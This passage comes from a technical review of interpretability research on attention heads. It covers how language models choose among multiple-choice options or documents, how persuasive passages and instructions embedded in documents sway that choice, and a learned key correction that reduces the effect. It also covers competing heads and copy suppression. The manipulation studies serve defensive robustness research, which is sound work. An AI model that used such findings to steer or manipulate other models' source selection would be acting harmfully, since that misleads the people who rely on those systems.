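| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 2, **2.5**, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.18, 0.81, 0.00, 0.00 |

Tripling $\beta$ sharpens the head's attention, but A still receives the most. The head attends most to B only if the options' own vectors change, as in the last row. If the approximation holds, the head's query does not affect which option receives the most attention.

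On new prompts, the approximation and the real head agreed on about 75% of the three most attended positions in Llama-3. The position that the approximation ranked first had, on average, only 0.6 points less attention than the real favourite. In Gemma-3 the shortfall was 6.8 points. (The formula leaves out position encoding, which the researchers kept when they fitted the directions. Removing it from the full calculation left the same option in front in at least 94% of prompts.)

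A single direction is surprisingly little, given that the heads Lee and colleagues studied used nine or ten to identify one object among nine. A head needs that many when the query must specify which item to read, but one can be enough if earlier layers have already compared each option with the question and recorded the result. Lieberum and colleagues found no such record at Chinchilla's option letters, but the model processes each letter before it sees the text of that option.

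### Steering with the feature

To test whether the feature controls the choice, Sun and colleagues erased it from all the keys of the decision heads, then added a chosen amount at the line break after one option. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so if the intervention had no effect, the model would choose the targeted option in exactly 25% of runs. When they added eight standard deviations, Llama-3 chose the targeted option in 56% of runs, Gemma-3 in 76%, OLMo-2 in 88% and Qwen3, where they changed both heads, in 90%. The rate stayed at 25% when they used random directions or changed what the heads copy instead of where they look.

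This is direct evidence that the feature can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature normally does, because options usually differ by far less than eight standard deviations. In Llama-3, even a shift of that size failed in 44% of runs, so other components must also substantially affect the answer in that model.

### Heads that write the feature

The feature is already on the option tokens when the decision head reads them, so earlier layers must have written it. To find those layers, the researchers made versions of the persuasive prompts that replaced the name of the promoted option with a generic phrase such as "a person", and kept the versions that the model answered correctly. They then copied the outputs of attention layers at the option tokens from one version of a prompt to the other.

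Most of the effect on the answer came from patching a few layers, generally several layers before the decision heads. Patching these layers also changed the gap in the routing feature between the correct option and the promoted one. Holding the decision heads' attention pattern fixed during the patch removed much of the effect, and copying only the patched run's pattern into an untouched run reproduced much of it. These layers therefore affect the answer largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

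Within these layers, Sun and colleagues picked eight heads per model and patched them all at once. In Llama-3, copying the heads' outputs from the version with the name into the version without it closed 72% of the gap in the correct option's probability, and copying in the other direction closed 46%. The figures were 12% and 63% in Gemma-3, and 32% and 26% in Qwen3, so the share of the effect that these heads cause ranges from modest to large depending on the model.

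From the text of the promoted option, these heads sent 39.7% of their attention to the persuasive passage. Of that share, 28.6% went to the option's name, which made up only 5.5% of the passage, and more than half went to ordinary words. The researchers had selected the heads partly for attending to the passage, so these figures are not independent evidence that this attention is why the heads matter.

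### Correcting the keys

The right option and the promoted one remain distinguishable inside the model after persuasion. Even when the model was answering wrongly, a linear classifier distinguished the tokens of the two options with 81 to 90% accuracy on new questions, using the vectors from which the decision heads compute their keys. This suggested that a small change to the keys could restore the right choice.

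Sun and colleagues left the model as it was and added a learned correction to the keys of the decision heads. In place of $W_K x$, each head used

$$W_K x + B\,(A^\top x)$$

where $A^\top$ extracts two numbers from the vector $x$ and $B$ turns them into an adjustment of the key. The table shows the results on held-out prompts, in percent.

| Model | Correct under persuasion | Clean answers kept | Chose the document with the instruction | Choices kept without an instruction |
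|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.7 → 75.1 | 95.2 | 83.7 → 36.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.6 → 79.9 | 95.7 | 51.6 → 22.9 | 82.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.8 → 90.1 | 96.4 | 47.1 → 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4 → 75.1 | 95.2 | 51.6 → 19.6 | 79.1 |

The correction does little harm on factual questions, but it changed between 18% and 32% of document choices when no document contained an instruction. A search system that used it would resist manipulation better but would often pick a different source from the one it ranked best without it.

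Reversing the sign of the correction reduced accuracy under persuasion to between 7% and 37%, so the same adjustment can make a model more or less persuadable depending on its sign. Training a correction on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect on the factual questions. When the researchers left one of the three kinds of appeal out of training, accuracy on that kind still rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

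### The argument against a correct-answer feature

All these prompts put the question first. The essay *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that a mark on the options cannot be the main way in which models answer multiple-choice questions. It defines a correct-answer feature as a direction, at the last token or tokens of an option, that indicates how correct the option is. The argument has five steps:

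1. A model can compute such a mark only from the text up to the end of the option, because no position receives information from later ones.
2. In some prompts, that text does not determine which option is right. The question may come after the options, or a decisive detail may. An option may also be right only relative to a later one, as when a prompt lists two hands in rock-paper-scissors and asks which would win.
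3. Models can answer such prompts.
4. They must therefore have some other mechanism.
5. If they used it only where a mark is impossible, different heads should do the work in the two cases. But the heads are nearly the same, so the other mechanism is probably the main one throughout.

The first step follows from how transformers work, but rock-paper-scissors supports the second step less than it seems to. The model can't mark the first hand as a winner or loser before seeing the second, but it can give it a neutral value of 0. After reading the second hand, it can mark that hand +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses, so the winner always has the higher number. The same method finds the largest number in a list if the model gives each number that beats all earlier ones a higher mark than any before it. Some evidence suggests that models keep such running records. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found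 in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the vectors at an option's letter differ according to whether the previous option was correct.

When the question comes after the options, the marks on the options can't depend on it. Suppose the options are an apple, a bus and a hammer, and the question then asks for either the fruit or the vehicle. The vectors at the options are identical in both cases, so if the query could only stretch or shrink the differences between fixed marks, the head would read the same option for both questions. The query must therefore carry something about the question, or the model must rely on positions after the question.

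### The same heads in both orders

The fifth step rests on an experiment with Llama 3 models. The essay uses three combinations of model and question type that reached at least 90% accuracy in both orders: a 70-billion-parameter model on school science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model on vocabulary, and another 3-billion-parameter model that only had to find a given word among the options. For each order, it lists the heads that together supplied at least 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The strongest heads were the same and ranked the same on both lists, and very few heads appeared on only one.

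This finding supports the fifth step only weakly, because direct effects reveal the heads that raise the letter's logit. Both orders need a head that copies the right letter to the output, however the model found the right option. Content gatherers, which act through the queries of other heads, had small direct effects in Chinchilla. Two ways of selecting an option could therefore produce the same list of final heads. The author acknowledges this and adds that one set of heads might be able to use either mechanism.

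A model that depends on marks should do worse when the question comes last, so requiring 90% accuracy in both orders removes such models from the comparison. Llama 3.1-8B, for instance, scored 91.6% on one set of questions with the question first and 55.2% with the question last. We would expect a drop of that size if the model relied heavily on marks on the options.

In their work on persuasion, Sun and colleagues showed by intervention that a mark on the option tokens can determine the answer, which a list of direct effects could not have detected. But the essay's example of a question placed after the options shows that their rank-one description cannot hold for every prompt order. A head's score could contain both a term for the mark and a term that matches the query with the option's content. The mark could then decide the answer when the question comes first, but the match would have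 to decide it when the question comes last.

### Marks when the question comes first, matching when it comes last

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested both orders by intervention, mainly on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model had to pick an item from a list, such as the fruit.

When the question came last, the model relied on what the researchers call filter heads. They copied the queries of 79 such heads from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. The transfer still worked in 80% of cases when the first list had no fruit in it, so the queries did not simply contain the earlier answer. Heads found with objects also worked for people's professions (84%), but not for rhymes (4%). The match also depended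 on the keys. When the researchers swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, as well as copying the queries, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

Stopping these heads from reading the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. In a version with lettered options, disabling 45 heads reduced accuracy to 0.4%.

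When the question came first, copying queries had almost no effect. The researchers suspected that, in this order, the model marked each item as it read it. To test this, they planted a mark by replacing every item's vectors with vectors from runs with other questions. Only one item's vectors came from a run in which that item was the right answer. The model chose that item, although it answered neither the question in the prompt nor another question whose traces they had copied to the last positions. When the question came last, planting the mark had little effect.

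The two mechanisms also overlap. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still worked in 40% of cases when the researchers put them into prompts with the question last. So the last position keeps a description of what to look for even when the model relies mainly on the marks.

Planting a mark in this way replaces everything the model had computed about an item. Wong and colleagues changed only a single direction at the line break after each option, which they had found by training a classifier to tell correct options from incorrect ones. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, again with the question first, on pairs of prompts in which the correct answer had a different letter. When they copied the value along this direction from the correct option A in one prompt to the option labelled A in the other, the model's answer moved 75 to 87% of the way to A in Llama and 38 to 45% in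 Qwen. When they instead copied each value to the option with the same text, the answer did not move towards A.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is linked to the letter, but a simple mark of correctness would give the same result. Copying that mark to the option with the same letter would mark a wrong option as right, while copying it to the option with the same text would change little, because the model had already marked that option as right.

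### An experiment that could decide

These results suggest that models probably use marks when the question comes first and matching when it comes last. But the results come from different heads, models and interventions, and no experiment has yet tested Sun and colleagues' decision heads in both orders.

A decisive test would run the same questions and options with the question first and with the options first, and make two changes separately. The first would swap the option-routing feature between the right option and a wrong one, keeping it within its normal range. The second would leave the options unchanged and replace the decision heads' queries with those from a prompt with a different question about the same options. If marks are the main mechanism when the question comes first, the swap should change the answer in that order and the new queries should not. If the new queries change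 the answer in both orders, the essay is right that models match options to the question throughout, and the marks are at most an aid.

### A choice spread over many heads

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the options always come before the question. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside, and the model had to give the letter inside a named shape. As with the filter heads, the queries carried the request. When the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape were replaced with those from another prompt, the model answered for that prompt's shape in 81% of cases. When the keys that eight heads read from the image were replaced with those from another image, the model looked where the requested shape was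 in that other image in 83% of cases.

When several panels contained the shape, the model had to list all their letters. After each letter, it chose which matching panel to read next, generally the nearest one to the right that it had not yet listed. To see when it chose, Gandikota and colleagues hid the next panel from the text, starting at a certain layer. The model skipped that panel and went to the one after it in 72% of lists when the hiding started at layer 20, but in only 3% when it started at layer 25, so by layer 25 it had already chosen.

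They then searched layers 16 to 25 for the heads responsible. They ranked the heads by how much each one contributed to the next letter's lead over its rivals, and separately by how far it shifted attention to the next panel. Setting the outputs of the top 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads to zero left the next letter unchanged in 87.1 to 99.0% of cases. They did find small groups of heads for other steps. Sixteen heads match the named shape to its panel, and once the model has chosen a panel, 32 "gaze heads" read the letter from it.

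Like the gaze heads, head 17.24 in Llama-3 reads from a place that earlier layers have singled out. So a head's large effect on the answer doesn't mean that it selects the answer by itself.

Even if only a few heads make the choice, self-repair could also explain why the answer stayed the same after ablation. Copying head outputs from another run is a better test because it puts a rival choice into the model instead of only removing outputs. Copying the best set of 64 heads from a separate search moved the answer to the panel chosen in the other run in 61.9% of cases, and no smaller set did better in the tests used to select it. When the researchers held the gaze heads' queries fixed, copying those 64 outputs had no effect. Many heads therefore contribute to the choice, which reaches the answer through the queries of the few heads that read the panel.

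## Heads that support different answers

Many heads can contribute to the same choice, as they did with the strips of panels, but heads can also push towards different candidates. For candidates A and B, we can write the logit difference as

$$D = \sum_h c_h + r$$

where $c_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $r$ is everything else, mainly the feed-forward layers. Two heads compete on a prompt if A and B are both live candidates, the heads' contributions have opposite signs, and changing one contribution changes the sign of $D$.

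A candidate is live if the model has some basis for producing it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradict a fact, for example by naming the wrong author of a book. Small models almost always repeated the false author. However, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the real author even without the false statement, so the false author had no stored answer to compete with.

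The last condition excludes disagreements that don't affect which answer wins. If two heads add +1.5 and −1 to A's lead and the rest of the model adds +5, removing either head leaves A ahead. The result also depends on how experimenters change a head's contribution, so anyone who claims that heads compete should state whether the contribution was removed, replaced with an average or multiplied by five.

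Contributions to one logit can be misleading, as these invented numbers show.

| Component | Contribution to Mary | Contribution to John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Head 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Only head 2 lowers Mary's logit, but it lowers John's by the same amount, so it doesn't compete with either of the other heads. Head 3 raises Mary's logit but raises John's more, so it competes with head 1. Removing head 1 would put John's logit 1.5 above Mary's.

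### Opposition that every token receives

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much of a model's output pushes against the token it predicts. Oskin calculated how much each component raised or lowered the predicted token's logit. These components were single feed-forward units and attention channels, which are smaller than heads (each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). Across 18 models, the contributions that lowered the logit added up to a median of seven times the net support. At that ratio, a net support of 10 logits would be about 80 logits of upward contributions minus 70 of downward ones.

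Ignoring the signs of components' contributions makes a prediction seem to depend on far more components than it does. In a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, the 53 components with the largest positive contributions supplied 90% of the net support. When contributions were measured by absolute value, it took 23,971 of the model's 46,080 components to reach 90% of the total.

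To test whether the downward contributions suppress particular rivals, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions in each of six models. The two positions in a pair follow the same four tokens, but earlier text leads the model to predict X confidently at one and Y at the other. Where the model predicts Y, X is a plausible candidate that lost. In the released GPT-2 small, the downward contributions to the loser's logit were 0.86 times as large as the upward ones. The ratio was 0.88 for another token among the model's top fifty and 1.01 for a random token. Removing the eight components that most lowered the loser's logit raised it by 1.6, and removing the eight that most lowered the top-fifty token's logit raised it by 1.8.

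The losing candidate had net support in at least 95% of pairs, but the winner had more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that most supported the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs. Removing the eight components that most opposed the loser made the loser win in only 8 to 26% of pairs.

Most of this opposition therefore resembles head 2 in the table, in that it is large but doesn't favour one candidate over another. The test could still miss a head that suppresses a candidate through many channels at once, since removing eight channels might remove only a small part of its effect. It also used ordinary text, where the losing token may not appear in the prompt, whereas the heads best known for lowering a candidate's logit act on tokens that do appear there.

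### Opposite biases on the same task

Part of the opposition that Oskin measured doesn't depend on the text. Each component's average contribution over many positions made up about half of the total in GPT-2 small and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models. These constant averages can give two heads opposite signs even when they extract the same information.

In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) found heads that support different answers in a small transformer with one layer of 16 heads and no feed-forward layer. The model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. It must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence token.

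A single head can solve the counting part by averaging. Suppose it attends equally to every 0 and 1 and ignores the 2s. If $f$ is the share of 1s among the digits it reads, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the vectors it takes from a 0 and a 1, its output (leaving out the few other tokens) is

$$(1-f)\,v_0 + f\,v_1$$

The output moves along a line from $v_0$ to $v_1$ and passes the midpoint when $f$ is one half, so a simple threshold gives the answer. The successful heads attended about equally to 0s and 1s, and at most a tenth as much to 2s. When the researchers removed all attention to 2s and kept the attention to 0s and 1s within a factor of ten of each other, all 16 heads performed almost perfectly.

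When the researchers fitted a new threshold to each head's output in the unmodified model, about half of the heads separated the two kinds of string with more than 98% accuracy. But when they tested each head with the model's own output layer and the other heads zeroed, all but one scored 50%, the same as guessing. The output layer gave most heads a strong bias towards either 4 or 5.

Two invented heads show how this works. Let $e$ be +1 if the string has more 1s and −1 otherwise. Head A contributes $3+e$ to the logit of 4 minus the logit of 5, and head B contributes $-3+e$. Alone, A always gives 4 and B always gives 5, so each is right half the time. Their sum is $2e$, which always has the right sign.

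A and B meet the definition of competition, because their contributions have opposite signs and zeroing one can change the answer. But both supply the same evidence, and only their biases conflict. Mean ablation shows this, because replacing B's output with its average of −3 leaves a total of $e$, so the answer stays correct. If two heads' contributions still have opposite signs after we subtract their averages, the heads support different answers on that particular prompt.

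Zsámboki and colleagues trace the biases to the second part of the task, in which the same output layer must also produce the end token after a 4 or 5. The biases balance these two requirements. A large language model has many more functions to balance, so opposite signs alone are weak evidence that two heads favour different answers.

### A false statement against a stored fact

In much of the early research on competing heads, researchers gave a model a false statement and then asked it about the same fact. The main studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

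In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". One head favoured the memorised city and another favoured the city in the prompt. On prompts that the model had answered from memory, reversing the first head's output cut the share of memorised answers to at most 14%.

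*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) generalised this contrast into a division between "memory heads", which promote stored knowledge, and "context heads", which promote information in the prompt. Their method, PH3, finds both groups by patching and disables one to favour the other. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), Li, Chen and Tong ran PH3 on six kinds of facts, including capitals, authors and company headquarters, and measured how often three models gave the true answer.

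Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, examined what the heads write. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, so the model could have given either answer. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases.

Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured "Google". The first three are the name movers from the IOI task. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied almost 70% of all the contributions that favoured "Apple" over "Google". But these two heads also attended mainly to "Google", and they lowered its logit more than any other head did. They did not raise the logit of "Apple", which they supported less than the average head in their layers did. Calling them "factual heads" is misleading because they help the true answer only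 by lowering the logit of the false one.

Ortu and colleagues tested the two heads by multiplying their attention weights on "Google" by five after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of times the true answer won before and after this and other interventions.

| Intervention | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues, two heads ablated | GPT-2 small | 4.13 | 0.65 |
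| Ortu and colleagues, attention of two heads × 5 | GPT-2 small | 4 | 50 |
| Ortu and colleagues, attention of three heads × 5 | Pythia 6.9B | 30 | 50 |
| PH3, run by Li and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 11.3 | 41.1 |
| PH3, run by Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 82.0 |
| PH3, run by Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 11.0 | 78.1 |

Ablating the two heads could barely change the outcome, because the false answer already won 96% of the time. Strengthening them often changed it, so they compete with the heads that copy "Google", at least under that intervention. "Apple" can win when the logit for "Google" falls only if other parts of the model have already given "Apple" a high logit. The researchers chose the factor of five because it worked best of the four they tried, so the results show what these heads can do when amplified, not how much they normally contribute.

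The true answer won more often when it resembled the false one. In Pythia 6.9B, it won almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs. The outcome therefore depends on the particular words as well as on the source of the information.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked how far Yu and colleagues' findings about model behaviour hold for newer models. As in the earlier study, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Yu and colleagues had also found that models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in the training data. This held clearly in 17 of the 31 newer models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads.

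### Whether a head always supports the same source

In GPT-2 small, the name movers raise the correct name in the IOI task and the false answer in Ortu's prompts, while head 10.7 lowers both. Each head performs the same operation in both cases, raising or lowering a word it attends to, and the prompt determines whether this helps the right answer. This is a reason to doubt that a head supports the same source in different prompts, as the division into memory heads and context heads assumes it does.

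Li and colleagues tested the assumption directly on a dataset that Fouilhé and colleagues call ParaConflict. The dataset states each false claim either in one sentence or in a coherent passage that elaborates on it. Li and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in Gemma and measured how the probability of the prompt's answer changed on questions about capitals. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most when the claim was stated in one sentence.

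| Head removed | One false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads helped the prompt's answer in one version and hurt it in the other. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would normally count as a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

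These figures don't prove that the heads wrote something different. They are changes in probability, and the stored answer's probability started at only about 0.03 with the coherent passage. It had much more room to rise than to fall, so damaging almost any part of the model could raise it and look like a shift toward memory. The effects of ablation also include how later layers react. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the logit difference would show whether the head itself changed.

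Li and colleagues do show, in a simplified two-layer transformer, how a single head can support both sources. The first layer marks which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The head in the second layer gives the marked token a score of $C_1$ and the subject of the stored fact a score of $C_2$. From the marked token it copies the prompt's answer with strength $C_3$, and from the subject it writes the fact with strength $C_4$. Since the softmax turns scores into weights, the prompt's answer wins if

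$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

Here the two answers compete within one head. Without the mark, the head recalls the fact instead of copying, even though its matrices have not changed. The researchers also showed that training on both tasks can produce such a head, under strong simplifications such as attention without a softmax.

Small changes to a prompt can also change behaviour a lot. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93%, but in several newer models it fell. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the usual question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Researchers who use only one wording can't tell whether a head supports memorised answers or merely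 responds to that wording.

Some heads are more consistent. Li and colleagues searched for heads that had the desired effect, or at least no opposite effect, on three kinds of prompts: those without a conflict, those with one false sentence and those with a coherent passage. Heads they selected using only questions about capitals also worked for questions about sports, authors and companies. So the labels "memory" and "context" can describe some heads over a range of prompts, but researchers have to check that range.

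### Whether the effects of several heads add

When Li and colleagues disabled heads in Gemma with the coherent passages, the stored answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 after the most effective single intervention, and to 0.24 when they combined the top three. This increase would be expected if several heads each favour the wrong answer. However, combining the top ten raised the probability to only 0.14.

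Even if the contributions to the logits added exactly, the probabilities wouldn't. But the stored answer's probability would keep rising if each intervention still helped that answer after the others, so the fall shows that some interventions have a different effect when combined. Oskin saw a similar pattern when removing components in order of their contribution. In 11 to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more components restored an answer that removing fewer had changed.

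Kadu and colleagues' finding that the outputs of two heads combine almost as a sum is consistent with this, because they held the later head's output fixed. In an ordinary ablation, the later head's output can change when the earlier head is ablated.

The two-layer model shows how this can make an intervention fail. Both heads help copy the false answer, so testing each head separately identifies both as context heads. But removing the first head also removes the mark, and the second head then starts to recall the fact. Removing both heads therefore removes the factual answer that the researchers wanted.

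Li and colleagues designed Just Run Twice (JuICE) to avoid this problem. JuICE first runs the model normally and saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's new output, using a negative scale for heads that support the unwanted answer. In the two-layer model, this subtracts what the second head wrote when it was copying in the first run and keeps the fact that it writes in the second.

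The next table compares PH3 with JuICE and a version of JuICE that runs only once. Each figure is the percentage of true answers, averaged over the six kinds of facts.

| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2B, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
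| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With JuICE, both models were almost as accurate as they were without a conflict. Its advantage over a single run supports the view that later heads react to changes in earlier ones. The comparison with PH3 is less direct because the two methods also select different heads. On single false sentences, PH3 did almost as well as JuICE in Llama 2, so its assumption that the groups of heads are separate can be good enough for one model and one kind of prompt.

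### Conflicts between two stored facts

A conflict can also arise when a model learns two answers to the same question in training. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on invented biographies, in which 1,000 people each had two versions of one detail, such as the university they attended. They also trained the models on contradictory versions of real facts from DynamicQA, a dataset of facts that change or are disputed. The prompts then asked for the detail without giving either answer.

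In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell through most of the layers whether or not the model had learned conflicting facts. From layer 40 of 48, it rose in the version that had learned them and kept falling in the version that had not. The other three models also showed this difference in their late layers.

For each prompt, Pham and colleagues found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. They then excluded the heads that strongly supported both answers. The table shows how many heads remained on average, and how often JuICE switched the model to the other answer when it amplified all 30 heads for that answer.

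| Model | Specialised heads, invented people | Specialised heads, real facts | Switched, invented people | Switched, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13.4 | 10.6 | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 13.9 | 7.1 | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 5.3 | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Most of the heads that most strongly supported one answer therefore also strongly supported the other. We would expect this if many heads recall universities in general, or facts about the person, and only small differences between their contributions decide which university the model outputs. Such heads have a large effect on both logits but little effect on the difference between them.

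In OPT 2.7B, zeroing the 30 heads that most supported the model's answer switched it for 47.6% of the invented people. Zeroing only the specialised heads among those 30 switched it for 99.4%. For real facts, the rate was about 51% either way. With JuICE, using only the specialised heads was at least as effective as using all 30, in every model and for both kinds of facts.

Changing a few heads was usually not enough to switch a model's answer. In tests with the invented people, Pham and colleagues patched attention heads with activity copied from other prompts that produced the rival answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching the top five heads of the best layer switched 42.7% of answers, compared with 62.6% for the whole attention layer and 98.4% for 30 heads chosen from several layers. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding figures were 14.6%, 23.5% and 77.2%.

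The 30 heads also differed from prompt to prompt. To look for heads that resolve conflicts in general, the researchers selected those among the top contributors on at least half of the prompts, which gave 5 to 27 heads per model. Patching these heads switched only 2.8 to 29.3% of answers about real facts. Pham and colleagues therefore doubt that models have a dedicated circuit for conflicts, though their search was too simple to rule one out. Their results are consistent with the idea that each fact has its own set of supporting heads, that these sets overlap considerably, and that the model outputs the fact with more support.

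### Conflicts among examples

One worked example in a prompt may contradict the rest. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, from up to eight examples. Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. In the arithmetic task, when this change turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the changed example's rule in 81% of cases.

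Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend unusually strongly to an example at a particular position and change their output sharply when that example is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, are the heads whose contribution to the right rule's lead over the wrong rule falls most when the wrong example is present. The measure used for susceptible heads is close to the definition of competition because it tracks a change in the logit difference.

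The researchers then ablated 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind in the arithmetic task. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 11.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B, 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9% in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads slightly reduced accuracy. The selected heads therefore contribute to the errors, but removing them recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy, especially in Qwen3-4B.

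Of the 20 most susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B, 10 were also in the top 20 for a second task, learning invented words. Only 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads were the same in both tasks. The late heads may thus do a more general job, while the place a head attends to depends more on the task.

### Conflicts between an image and stored knowledge

A much smaller group of heads can decide the answer when a picture contradicts what a model has learned. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models of 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The models answered the first question well, but they answered the second correctly in only 17.7 to 55.7% of cases and often gave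 the colour in the picture instead.

To find the heads involved, the researchers used pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They patched each head's output from the run on one question into the run on the other. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a clear effect, and between 8 and 24 heads per model shifted the model towards the answer to the question that the patched output came from.

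Ablating this group changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Without these heads, the models generally gave the colour in the picture for both kinds of question. Ablating the heads that had the opposite effect in the patching test changed at most 19.2% of answers, so the two sources don't have equal and opposite groups of heads supporting them.

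Most of the important heads didn't write a colour. A few late heads did, and in more than 80% of examples the picture's colour was among the 20 tokens that changed most in their output between the two questions. Many of the other important heads affect the answer by changing the input to later heads. These "routing heads" can determine which colour wins even if their own contribution to the logit difference is close to zero. Under the definition above, only the heads that write the colours compete, and routing heads affect the outcome without competing.

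How the researchers selected heads may explain part of the asymmetry. They kept the picture the same and changed only the question, so the search was more likely to find heads that carry the request for the usual colour. Removing these heads could simply make the model answer as if the word "usually" were absent. When the researchers changed the picture and kept the question, they found heads whose removal changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Identifying the colour in the picture therefore also depends on particular heads in some models, though less strongly.

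Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with pictures of other unusual scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand. They found most of the same heads, including all 12 in the largest model. Ablating the groups found this way changed 38.1 to 59.3% of the answers based on knowledge and 3.7 to 14.3% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant in one of the five models.

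## Heads that push down the leading answer

GPT-2 small almost always gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in the IOI task, but two of its heads, 10.7 and 11.10, consistently reduce Mary's lead. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, which they also used to find the name movers. Replacing either head's direct contribution to the logits raised the logit difference, while replacing a name mover's lowered it.

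Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend mainly to the correct name, but the vector they write points away from that name's output direction. To test this across many names, the researchers passed the vector at each name through each head's value-output circuit with the sign reversed. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

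One speculation is that these heads help the model "hedge", because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. A task the model nearly always gets right is a poor test of this.

### Copy suppression step by step

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web text. They concluded that it mostly performs one operation, which they call copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war", it works like this:

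1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text. The stream at "and" then points partly along the output direction of "love".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from this stream. The query matches the key at "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's value-output circuit writes a vector that points away from the output direction of "love". This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

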